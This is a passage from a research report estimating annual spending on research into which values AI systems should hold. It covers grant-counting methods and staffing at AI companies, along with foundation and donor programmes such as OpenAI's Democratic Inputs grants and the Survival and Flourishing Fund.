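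A completed payment may not be research spending yet. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million. McAleese left it out of his chart. Including it would have made 2021 look like an extraordinary year for research, although most of the money had only moved from a donor to an institution that might spend it over decades. In 2025, according to Manifund, the institute listed eight grants worth $7.08 million. Those grants belong in a count of research spending, each with its own share for work on AI values.

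McAleese's chart counted large multi-year grants in the year Open Philanthropy made them, such as a 2021 grant of $11 million over five years for a research centre. He noted that this made the totals swing from year to year, so he calculated a moving average, which he revised after a reader questioned the weights. The revised version gives 40% weight to the current year's total and 60% to the previous year's average.

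Smoothing makes a trend easier to see, but it spreads every grant over the years in the same proportions, whether the grant lasts one year or ten. If 40% of a grant is counted in the first year and each later year gets 60% of the previous year's amount, a $5 million grant adds $2 million to the first year, $1.2 million to the second, $720,000 to the third and smaller amounts after that. If the terms are available, spreading each grant evenly over its own term is better.

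Exchange rates add another, usually smaller, source of error. There are several conventions:

- FDL (2025), a note on tracking development banks, converts African Development Bank payments at the average rate for the month of disbursement.
- CGAP (2024), a survey of international funders, converts commitments at the rate on the last day of the year.
- CIF describes two sets of accounts for the same projects, one using the rate on the date of approval and the other the latest rate. Some amounts differ between them for that reason alone.

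For annual research spending, the year's average exchange rate is the most natural choice, because researchers are paid throughout the year. In most years, the choice of rate changes the converted value of a euro or sterling grant by a few percent, far less than an error in the grant's term or values share would. It is important to use the same rule throughout and to keep the original currency in the list so that someone else can redo the conversion.

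### Money that appears in two lists

Many funders give money to other funders. This regranting puts the same dollar into two databases. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and McAleese removed those gifts from Open Philanthropy's total before adding it to the fund's.

McAleese could instead have kept the gifts and cut the fund's own grants, which would have given a different total. In 2023 the fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made $6.67 million in grants, of which he attributed about $4.3 million to AI safety. Removing the gift leaves $4.3 million, the amount the fund spent on AI safety. Counting the whole gift as AI safety and cutting the fund's safety grants by 46%, the share of its grantmaking that the gift could cover, would give $5.4 million. This total is higher because it counts the whole gift as AI safety,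 although about a third of the fund's grants went to other subjects.

It is therefore better to keep the record closest to the research and remove the one further away. This matters even more for values research, where a fund might spend only a twentieth of its money on the subject. But this removes the original donor from the list, so a table that credits each funder needs a separate column for where the money came from.

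Regranting is still common. Manifund lists a $25.6 million, three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes hundreds of small grants. Manifund expects such double counting to make little difference overall. That is plausible for AI safety as a whole, since a few very large funders dominate the total. But values research is such a small field that counting one grant twice could noticeably change its total.

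The verb "direct" is another sign that a gift may be counted twice. In its 2025 Letter from the CEO, Coefficient Giving said that it had directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main source of funds. Some of those donors may publish their own lists of gifts. Longview Philanthropy poses the same problem because it moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors. Anyone adding up the spending should count a gift only once if it appears in both an adviser's total and a donor's list.

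Recipients also announce their income. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports commitments that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Such announcements are useful for finding grants that funders haven't published. But if the funders' grants are already in the list, adding the recipient's $30 million would count them twice.

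### A government programme with private money

A similar problem arises when governments and foundations share the cost of a programme. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a competition for research on guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million, half in each of the 2023 and 2024 financial years. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and said NSF would regrant the money to research projects.

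Adding the two records gives $25 million, but the programme's total was $20 million, of which $15 million was public money. The competition also named Good Ventures as a partner, but this probably doesn't mean there was a third contribution, since Good Ventures provided most of Open Philanthropy's money.

NSF announced the programme's first awards as a single sum, $10.9 million for 11 projects, without giving each funder's share. If Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of every award, in line with its share of the programme, it would have contributed about $2.7 million and the government about $8.2 million. This assumption is reasonable for a table of funders, but it doesn't affect the total.

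The annual total also depends on whether grants are counted when they are offered or as they are spent. Smaller projects could last up to three years and larger ones up to four. If the first 11 projects all ran for three or four years, they would spend between $2.7 million and $3.6 million a year. McAleese counted $10 million from the programme as academic funding for 2023. That fairly describes the money on offer that year, but it is about three times what the researchers would have spent in a typical year of their projects.

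The programme contributes nothing to the narrow count of values research because it paid for work on making systems reliable, such as software that can stop a self-driving car before an accident. One project, at the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois, is to develop algorithms that check whether AI programs obey safety constraints. Its values share is also zero, even though its description says that its analysis will help align AI with human values and societal norms.

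### Spending inside companies

Companies rarely give grants to their own employees, so the formula can't find most of their research. The usual substitute is to estimate the number of people and what each one costs:

annual company spending = number of staff × values share × salary × overhead multiplier

The multiplier turns a salary into the full cost per employee. McAleese estimated that payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to a salary, not counting offices, travel or computing. To include those, he used the tax returns of two nonprofit research organisations and divided each one's total expenses by its wages. The ratio was 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 at Redwood Research. He settled on about 2 as a rule of thumb.

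He then applied it to the safety teams of four companies, roughly as they were in 2023:

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Full cost per employee | Estimated annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

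McAleese's model estimated the total at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought the central figure was probably too low, because companies such as OpenAI were likely to spend much more on computing than the nonprofits on which he based his multiplier.

The range may also be too narrow. The low ends of the four rows add up to about $12 million, and the high ends to $72.5 million. A narrower range is reasonable if the errors are independent, because all four companies are then unlikely to be at the bottom or top of their ranges at once. But some of these errors would affect every company together, and an error in the multiplier alone could account for most of the published range. If the right multiplier were 3.3 rather than 2, the central estimate would rise to about $53 million, and at 1.6 it would fall to about $26 million.

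For values research, the right multiplier depends mostly on how much computing the team uses. If there is any evidence about computing, it makes sense to estimate it separately, and otherwise to show the result with multipliers of both 1.6 and 3.3. Salary figures also need care, because AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares.

Suppose a company has eight people who each earn $300,000 a year and spend a quarter of their time on values research. With a multiplier of 2, that research costs 8 × 0.25 × $300,000 × 2, or $1.2 million a year. Adding the three invented grants brings the total to $2.53 million. If the company also pays for research at a university, that payment should be counted once, as a grant, and left out of the company's overheads.

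### Why the academic estimate was so wide

McAleese's estimate for universities ran from $220,000 to $64 million a year, and most of that range came from the choice of which academics to count. The low figure included only those connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety research. The high figure also included other academics whose work contributes to AI safety.

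There is a serious argument for a high figure: universities do so much research on neighbouring subjects, such as making AI systems more transparent or robust, that the total could be large even if only a small share of it helps with the risks of advanced AI. According to McAleese, NSF alone spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. Counting 1% of that as safety research would give $10 million, and counting 6% would give $60 million, nearly the top of his range.

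McAleese's best guess for additional academic spending was only $1 million, or $11 million in 2023 with the NSF programme. He chose a low figure partly because he believed that funds already in his count, such as Open Philanthropy, paid for most of the academic safety groups he knew of, so their work was already in the total. That is a good reason to avoid a high figure for additional spending, but it doesn't show that academics do little safety work.

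Values research has the same problem, but worse, because large parts of philosophy, law and political science are neighbouring subjects. Collecting more university budgets would not reduce the range much unless whoever is counting first chose the narrow or the broad definition to decide which academics to include.

### What the records miss

Some grants are missing from public databases. Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant to an organisation named Resolution in July 2026 but had not added it to its list of grants by November, according to Manifund. In an earlier edition of its bulletin, Manifund said it did not know the total of Coefficient's unpublished safety grants. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants that it said it was finalising in June. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database also lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, roughly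 one in seven of all the grants the fund has made.

Donated computing is hard to price. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised to support British research on the safety and security of AI agents with computing that it "valued at $250 million" over five years. The formula would make that $50 million a year, before applying a values share that would probably be close to zero. But Nvidia set that value itself, and providing the computing may cost it much less. The researchers might also never have bought so much computing with cash. Manifund leaves the computing out of its main table. A count of research spending could list such gifts on a separate line and name whoever valued them.

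University salaries may be the largest gap in the count of spending on values research. Professors with permanent posts ordinarily do research as part of their salaried work, so they can write about AI's values for years without a grant. To use invented numbers, if 100 philosophers with a full cost of $200,000 a year each spent one day a week on the subject, their universities would be paying $4 million a year for it, and none of that would appear in a grant database.

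Grant paperwork can omit a university's contribution. NSF prohibited applicants to its safety programme from including voluntary cost sharing, in which the university offers to pay part of a project's cost. A university might still give a researcher time or equipment, but the proposal would not list it as a contribution. The best way to estimate this spending is to ask departments how their staff divide their time, or to sample researchers who publish on AI's values and estimate how much of their working year they spent on that research.

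Company budgets are missing because companies don't usually publish what each research team costs. Staff lists and job advertisements can support an estimate, but they don't show how much computing a team used or how its members divided their time. These estimates should be listed separately from grants in the total, with the assumed headcount, salary, multiplier and share of work on values beside them, so that anyone can replace an assumption if a company later publishes the actual number.

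## How much do AI companies spend on it?

AI companies probably spend between $4 million and $40 million a year on staff who do values research, with a middle estimate of about $13 million. These figures are for 2026, in US dollars, and use the narrow definition. The companies don't publish budgets for this work, so the estimate combines staff counts reported in the press, salaries from job advertisements and guesses about how staff divide their time. Grants to outside researchers are better documented but much smaller. They totaled about $1.2 million in 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit paid ten teams to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and less than $200,000 in each of the next two years.

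### Anthropic

The clearest example of values research at Anthropic is Claude's constitution, which describes the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, who joined from OpenAI in 2021, wrote the 23,000-word document and oversees it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI może mieć moralność?*, a Polish summary of a New York Times article. The first version took principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version draws more on Aristotle's virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules, because Anthropic hopes this will help Claude handle new situations better. Choosing between these approaches means deciding which values an AI should hold, so the staff time it takes meets the narrow definition.

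Several other philosophers work with Askell. Joe Carlsmith, who joined in 2025 after seven years at Open Philanthropy, also works on Claude's character, according to Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026). Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) adds Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion, and reports that Harvey Lederman announced in July 2026 that he was joining to work on "alignment and character". Lederman plans to keep teaching at New York University, so he may not be full-time. In June 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

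Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is harder to classify. It had nine people when The Verge profiled it in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, and no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* listed the question "what values do our systems have?" beside others about work, education and people's wellbeing. Research describing the values a model already has belongs in the broad count. The team's past projects also include Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to align a language model and belongs in the narrow count. A later advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), was for someone to test whether Claude's answers comply with its constitution. That is technical safety research, because the company has already chosen the principles.

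In March 2026 Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute by combining Societal Impacts with a team that studies the economy and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Anthropic lists among the institute's questions how society will help companies determine the appropriate values for AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute's staff at around 30. Counting all 30 as values researchers would put the cost at about $19 million a year at the middle rate used below. That is more than the middle estimate for the whole industry, and most of it would pay for economics and security testing.

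The estimate leaves out Anthropic's reward models team. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the team is excluded because making one more accurate does not settle whose preferences it should learn. Its work still sounds like values research in Anthropic's job listing for a *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models*, which describes improving how the company specifies and learns "human preferences at scale".

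### OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The company has repeatedly reorganised the teams closest to this subject:

- In January 2024 it announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers, to gather public views on how models should behave and build them into its systems.
- In August 2025 it told staff that its Model Behavior team of roughly 14 researchers would join Post Training, a larger group that improves models after their initial training. The team's founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a project on new interfaces, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025).
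- In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported.
- By August 2026 its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her among several departures, including that of Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment.

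These changes don't necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its spending on values research, since researchers who move to another team may keep doing the same work. The mission alignment team existed to promote OpenAI's aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and perhaps little of its work met the narrow definition. The Model Behavior merger matters more because that team shaped ChatGPT's personality.

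OpenAI still hires for such work. Its job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* is for a post on the Personality & Model Behavior team, which wants to understand how individual users would like ChatGPT to behave and to create models that feel tailored to each of them. Most of this is narrow alignment, since it starts from what the customer wants. Some of it must involve values research, because the team will have to decide how ChatGPT should respond to users who want flattery, or who want it to agree that their sister is plotting against them.

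Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, describes a team that trains models to understand users' requests, carry them out faithfully and report their own limitations. OpenAI calls this work "intent alignment" and distinguishes it from the "broader value alignment efforts" that it sits alongside. The share of the team's spending that goes to research into values is therefore zero or close to it. The advertisement doesn't give the size of the broader efforts.

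### Google DeepMind

Iason Gabriel, who divided alignment into technical and normative parts, leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality, according to Observer. Daily Nous lists Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas as philosophers there. Henry Shevlin, who joined more recently from Cambridge, has said his subjects are machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. Only part of that work concerns the values an AI should hold.

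Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, ran workshops in "moral imagination" at DeepMind. He helped engineering and product teams think through the ethical effects of their work and decide how to respond, for example by doing more research with users or changing how they introduced a feature. Teaching colleagues to notice ethical problems is mostly not research. Keeling's later work at Google is on the welfare of AI systems, according to the philosopher David Chalmers in a comment on the Daily Nous list. The narrow definition excludes most of that work too.

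### From six philosophers to "hundreds"

According to Rzeczpospolita, the New York Times found that DeepMind and Anthropic each employed at least six philosophers and together accounted for most such jobs at AI companies. Public lists support the count. The Daily Nous list names five philosophers at DeepMind, and Shevlin brings the total to six. It also names five people at Anthropic, including Lederman, and Chalmers adds Heather Whitney, a research counsel who completed most of a doctorate in philosophy. Her title doesn't show how much of her work, if any, concerns Claude's values.

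Sam Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, "We consulted like hundreds of moral philosophers," according to theaiphilosopher's *The Disturbing Sam Altman Interview That Should Alarm Us All*. The Week's wording implies that OpenAI employed these philosophers, but it only consulted them. If OpenAI had paid 300 philosophers $2,000 each, it would have spent $600,000 once. Employing 300 at the middle cost used below would take $192 million a year. The estimate excludes these consultations because there is no record of who took part and for how long.

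### Three estimates

The table converts the staff into full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on values research count as one.

| Work | Public headcount | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: constitution and character | At least 6 philosophers | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Anthropic: Societal Impacts | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI: model behaviour and Model Spec | About 14 in 2025 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
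| OpenAI: collective alignment | Unknown | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind: ethics and philosophy | At least 6 philosophers | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Other companies | Unknown | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | | 8 | 21 | 50 |

Anthropic and DeepMind each have six known philosophers, and the low case assumes that they spend half their time on values research. The high case doubles that number to allow for unlisted philosophers and colleagues from other fields, and counts all of their time. The middle figure is lower for DeepMind than for Anthropic because some of DeepMind's philosophers study consciousness. For Societal Impacts and OpenAI's model behaviour staff, the low, middle and high cases count about a tenth, a quarter and half of each team.

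The rows marked "unknown" are guesses. Readers of Daily Nous named philosophers who work on AI policy at Meta and responsible AI at Microsoft, but those fields include many subjects besides AI's values. A zero in the low case means only that public evidence doesn't rule out zero spending.

Salaries are much easier to find. One Anthropic advertisement for Societal Impacts offered $350,000 to $500,000. The other, from March 2026, was open to both junior and senior researchers and offered $350,000 to $850,000. In June 2025 OpenAI offered a model behaviour researcher $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares. Its advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000 to $500,000, plus shares. The estimate uses salaries of $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000.

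It multiplies those salaries by 1.6, the lower of the two nonprofit ratios that McAleese found, because computing is counted separately below. A higher ratio would also overstate ordinary overheads, since a desk costs no more for someone earning $400,000 than for someone earning $150,000. The full cost per employee is $480,000, $640,000 or $800,000.

| Annual spending on staff, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
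|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | $3.8 million | $13.4 million | $40 million |
| Broad definition | $5.0 million | $19.2 million | $64 million |
| Narrow definition, with more computing | $7.9 million | $27.7 million | $82.5 million |

The broad definition adds people who work on AI's values as one question among several, each at a weight of 0.3. The low case adds only the other eight members of Societal Impacts. The middle case adds 30 people, including the rest of OpenAI's model behaviour staff. The high case adds 100, the least well-supported number in the estimate, to allow for ethics and responsible-AI staff at larger companies such as Google and Microsoft.

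Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how much staff time goes into deciding what models should value. The high case has more than six times as many full-time equivalents as the low case, but salaries less than twice as high. The range would therefore shrink far more if each company published the staff years it spends on this work than if it published everyone's pay.

The totals also depend on pay. None of these advertisements is from DeepMind, where McAleese assumed a median of $200,000 in his 2023 estimate. Using that figure for DeepMind would reduce the middle total to about $11.8 million. If everyone in the high case earned $850,000, the top of Anthropic's range, the high total would be $68 million.

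The estimate leaves out shares, which could make a larger difference, because the advertisements don't give their value. If each of the 21 people in the middle case received shares worth as much as their salary, the total would rise by $8.4 million to $21.8 million. Later increases in the shares' value should be left out in any case. Rzeczpospolita reported that someone quoted by the New York Times thought Askell was probably a billionaire, but a rise in the value of shares she received years ago is not money that Anthropic spent on research in 2026.

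### Should computing and paid raters count?

The computing line in the table uses a multiplier of 3.3, the higher nonprofit ratio, instead of 1.6, which roughly doubles the total. This is a rough allowance for a team that runs many experiments, and it excludes the cost of training a commercial model.

There is a good case for including the cost of experiments. A philosopher can argue that a chatbot should disagree with its users more readily, but the company has to train or instruct a model to follow that principle, and compare its answers with the old version's, to find out how it behaves. When OpenAI's nonprofit launched Democratic Inputs, it limited the grants to questions about how models behave because that allowed such comparisons.

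There is a stronger case for leaving out the main training bill. A company that sells a chatbot has to train it on some set of principles, and would pay for nearly all of that computing even if it did no research into which ones to choose. Even a small share of the bill could also make up much of the total. If a company spent $1 billion on training and attributed 1% to its constitution, that hypothetical $10 million would be three-quarters of the middle estimate for staff across the whole industry. It makes sense to count the extra computing needed to compare possible values, but not the computing used to train the product on the chosen ones.

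Paid raters raise a similar problem. Both definitions exclude their wages as a cost of production, but one argument for including them is that raters' judgements may shape a model's values more than an essay by a staff philosopher does. Some raters are philosophers. In a comment on the Daily Nous list, Samuel Elgin describes occasional work for AI firms in which he gives a program a moral dilemma, questions it about the weak points in its argument and writes an assessment of its reasoning.

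The estimate excludes raters because they usually apply standards that a company has given them, and because they would dominate the total. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, 1,000 full-time raters would cost about $40 million a year, as much as the high estimate for staff. Elgin's work is closer to the boundary because he uses his own expertise to assess moral arguments. It would count if the company used his assessments to decide what good moral reasoning is, but not if it only used them as training data. Payments to people who take part in a study of whose judgements should count are a research cost, because the study couldn't happen without participants.

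### The Democratic Inputs grants

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered researchers ten grants of $100,000 to design democratic processes for deciding "what rules AI systems should follow", within the limits of the law. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, was the legal payer, so the same $1 million could appear in counts of both company and foundation grants. This section includes it because OpenAI staff ran the programme and built on its results.

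Applicants could write their own question or choose from a list. The list included how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's tastes and whether it should give medical or legal advice. It also included how varied the people should be when someone asks for a picture of "a CEO", and whether answers about women's rights should change from country to country. Each team had to try its process on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code for anyone to use. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, at least for now.

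OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance together selected ten winning teams, though far more were qualified. The winners had members from 12 countries, with backgrounds including law, journalism and peace-building. Their methods were quite different. One team built a chatbot that turned people's reactions to a scenario into "value cards" for them to review. Another gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements to show how strongly they felt.

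A team named Collective Dialogues worked with American participants to produce guidelines for AI assistants. Every guideline had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccine information. But in each session, a few people strongly objected to stopping an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and were outvoted.

Other results showed why this research costs more than a poll. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company would have to repeat the exercise or find a way to identify people's more stable values. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved. Most struggled to recruit people with poor access to technology. A team from the news organisation Rappler ran discussion groups in the Philippines and had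 trouble transcribing them because speech recognition tools worked badly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon.

The programme has a values share of 1, and all of its $1 million counts as 2023 spending because the teams did the work that year. OpenAI employees also ran the programme and helped the teams directly, but OpenAI did not report what this cost. At the middle cost per employee, the $1 million that funded ten teams would pay for about one and a half researchers at a company.

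OpenAI then announced the Collective Alignment team to turn these prototypes into a working system. This moved the spending from grants to salaries, so the public can no longer count it.

### The Duke grant

OpenAI's nonprofit also gave Duke University $1 million over three years, ending in 2025. The project, "Making Moral AI", aimed to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgements when moral considerations conflict in medicine, law and business, according to eWeek. The ethicist Walter Sinnott-Armstrong led it with Jana Schaich Borg, who studies social cognition and empathy.

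heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* describes the money as funding for a professorship. eWeek's account of a research project with two named investigators is more specific and probably more accurate. Little is known about the results. When the news site TechCrunch asked about the work, Sinnott-Armstrong said he was not allowed to discuss it.

An algorithm could predict very accurately that most people would give a kidney to a young mother before an elderly man, but this wouldn't show that the choice is fair. Only half of the grant therefore counts under the narrow definition, or about $167,000 a year if the three years were 2023 to 2025. Under the broad definition, 65% counts, or about $217,000 a year. With Democratic Inputs included, the narrow total is about $1.17 million for 2023 and $167,000 a year for 2024 and 2025.

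### Other company grants

Company grants for values research since then are hard to find. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project, but none of that programme counts as values research under the narrow definition. Under the broad definition 3% does, which would add only $225,000 over the life of the contribution.

The count includes no grants by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta in 2025 or 2026. Companies can support university researchers with small gifts, free use of their models or computing credits without publishing a list, so the amount these four gave is unknown. If each had paid for two projects at $100,000 a year per project, they would add $800,000 a year. That would greatly increase the total for grants but would be far smaller than the uncertainty about spending on staff.

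### The charge of ethics-washing

Some critics accuse AI companies of ethics-washing. According to The Week, they argue that hiring philosophers suggests that a company cares about safety and that its models are impressive enough to deserve serious thought, while the philosophers remain accountable to investors. Some also fear that the philosophers' research will become part of the companies' marketing. There is precedent for the worry, since other technology firms have publicised new ethics offices and later closed them.

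Deep Ganguli, who leads Societal Impacts at Anthropic, told The Verge that he looks for "inconvenient truths" that companies have reasons not to publicise, and that his team will tell the public about them. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the firms were "hiring good people" rather than public relations types, and that these people probe the issues. His opinion deserves some weight because he doesn't speak for a company, though Shevlin was once his doctoral student.

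The industry spends an estimated $13 million a year on values research. That is little enough for companies to spend on publicity, but it could also fund serious work by a small group of philosophers, so the figure can't settle the dispute. How companies use the research is better evidence. Askell's constitution helps determine how Claude behaves, which suggests that it wasn't written just for show. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It said it would build public views into its models, but it has since broken up or merged two of the teams closest to the subject and lost its head of ethics. Reorganisations can have ordinary business reasons, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown how often a philosopher's objection changed a product that was about to make money.

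Harcourt (2026) warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody. Even a company with excellent motives would be making choices for hundreds of millions of users, and it shouldn't be the only one paying people to think about those choices.

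## How much do foundations and private donors spend on it?

Under the narrow definition, foundations and private donors probably spend between US$0.6 million and US$7 million a year on values research as of late 2026, with a middle estimate of about $2 million. The broad definition gives about $5.3 million. Only $0.6 million of the $2 million comes from grants and programmes of known size. The rest depends on assumed budgets for two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. All these figures leave out the OpenAI Foundation's grants on AI risk, which could exceed everything else counted here.

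Donors have promised much larger sums for AI and society. Most of that money will pay for work on jobs, schools, art, journalism and religious life, where the question of what values an AI should hold rarely or never comes up.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Several of the field's largest donors want to stop AI from causing a catastrophe. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes an unusually detailed list of the grants it recommends. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers $34.33 million in grants. Twelve evaluators in three tracks estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn then decided how much to rely on each evaluator and made some final adjustments.

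Recipients had already received $6.15 million of the $34.33 million when the fund announced the grants. Another $9.71 million was available only if they raised matching donations from others.

Five of the recommended organisations do work that at least partly meets the narrow definition. All five grants are for general support, so the share of each that goes to values research depends on the organisation's work as a whole. The scores below are judgements.

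| Organisation | Recommended | Narrow share | Broad share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | 1 | 1 | It studies how to find out what people value and design AI accordingly. |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | 0.5 | 0.65 | It works on democratic decisions about AI, and only some of them concern AI's own values. |
| Forethought Research | $103,000 | 0.2 | 0.29 | The character of AI models is one of its many subjects. |
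| Compassion in Machine Learning | $83,000 | 0.3 | 0.51 | Much of its work is on making models compassionate, a value it has already chosen. |
| EthicsNet Creed.Space | $80,000 | 0.3 | 0.51 | It mainly builds tools for giving AI a chosen set of values. |

The narrow total is $316,000 and the broad total is $389,000, or about 0.9% and 1.1% of the money recommended. Counting all five grants in full would give $610,000, or 1.8%. The list also has borderline cases, such as $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and $166,000 for a team that investigates worldviews at the research group Rethink Priorities. The estimate leaves out both teams, which would add about $101,000 to the broad total if AI's values were one question among several in everything they do.

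The share would have been much smaller without the fund's two specialised tracks, on fairness and on freedom. The six evaluators in the main track recommended $14.97 million, of which only $66,000 was for these five organisations, all of it for Forethought. The three evaluators in the fairness track, including the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, recommended $1.8 million, of which $329,000 (18%) was for the five. How much a safety donor spends on values research may therefore depend heavily on who advises them.

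The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. If the shares stayed the same, about $180,000 to $370,000 would go to values research under the narrow definition.

### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder, but its main funding categories don't include values research. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety, governance and policy, and capacity building (training people and supporting organisations). "Transformative AI" means AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A study of who should decide an AI's principles could still be funded under governance, so the lack of a separate category doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving spends nothing on values research.

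The estimate assumes that Coefficient Giving spends $100 million a year on AI and gives values research the same share as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. This adds $900,000 under the narrow definition and $1.1 million under the broad one. These figures could easily be too high, since Coefficient Giving has no equivalent of the fairness track that made a large difference to Tallinn's grants. They could also be too low, because a single large grant to a philosophy centre would exceed them.

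Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, recently gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million to start the Global Priorities Research Group (Weinberg, 2026, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*). The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas will lead the group's research on which problems matter most and what to do about them. The group will focus mainly on the large-scale challenges of transformative AI, but will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings.

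AI's values are only one part of that agenda, so the grant has a narrow share of zero and a broad share of 0.09. The annual amount depends on how long the money is meant to last, which Weinberg does not report. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford $3.33 million over four years for comparable research. If the LSE grant also lasts four years, it comes to $1.3 million a year, of which the broad count includes $119,000. The broad count would include $159,000 a year if the grant lasts three years, or $95,000 if it lasts five.

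Open Philanthropy later gave the Oxford institute about $2.5 million more for its running costs. It described the institute's subject as "foundational cause prioritization research", meaning research into which of the world's problems deserve the most attention. Neither Oxford grant would count as values research, because neither was directed at AI.

Coefficient Giving is also funding work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the expected total at $10 million to $30 million and states that the call is not for new AI tools. Both counts exclude this funding because it concerns AI's effects on people rather than the values AI should hold. An individual project could still qualify, such as one on whether a health chatbot in rural Kenya should defer to a patient's family as much as the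 patient does.

### Digital minds

Some donors pay for research on "digital minds", which are AI systems that may be conscious or have interests of their own. Many philosophers work in this field, but most of its questions fall outside the narrow definition.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a call that closed in July 2026, offered three kinds of support:

- Grants for organisations and projects, typically of $50,000 to $2 million.
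- Research fellowships lasting one or two years, at $55,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Stipends for people who want to move into the field.

One of the call's nine areas of interest, aligning AI models with compassion and wellbeing, is close to values research. Longview says it wants companies to develop models that consider the interests of sentient beings, and that work on AI character "seems especially important here". If a fellow spent a year working on what a chatbot's character should be, that work would meet the narrow definition.

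The other eight areas include public communication, tests of ways to improve an AI system's welfare, and legal research on how governments should respond to machines that seem sentient. Some of this work is also relevant to what AI systems should value. For instance, Longview is interested in how AI agents should interact with one another and in using citizens' assemblies to help society respond. Longview's digital minds programme therefore has a narrow share of 0.1 and a broad share of 0.16 in the estimate.

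The size of the programme is harder to judge. Weinberg says Longview has made a "large grant" to the University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, but he does not give the sum. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* mentions about $2.5 million in projects that staff have vetted but nobody has funded. The estimate is based on an assumed budget of $5 million a year, twice that backlog. This gives $500,000 under the narrow definition and $800,000 under the broad one, and both would change in proportion if the true budget were different.

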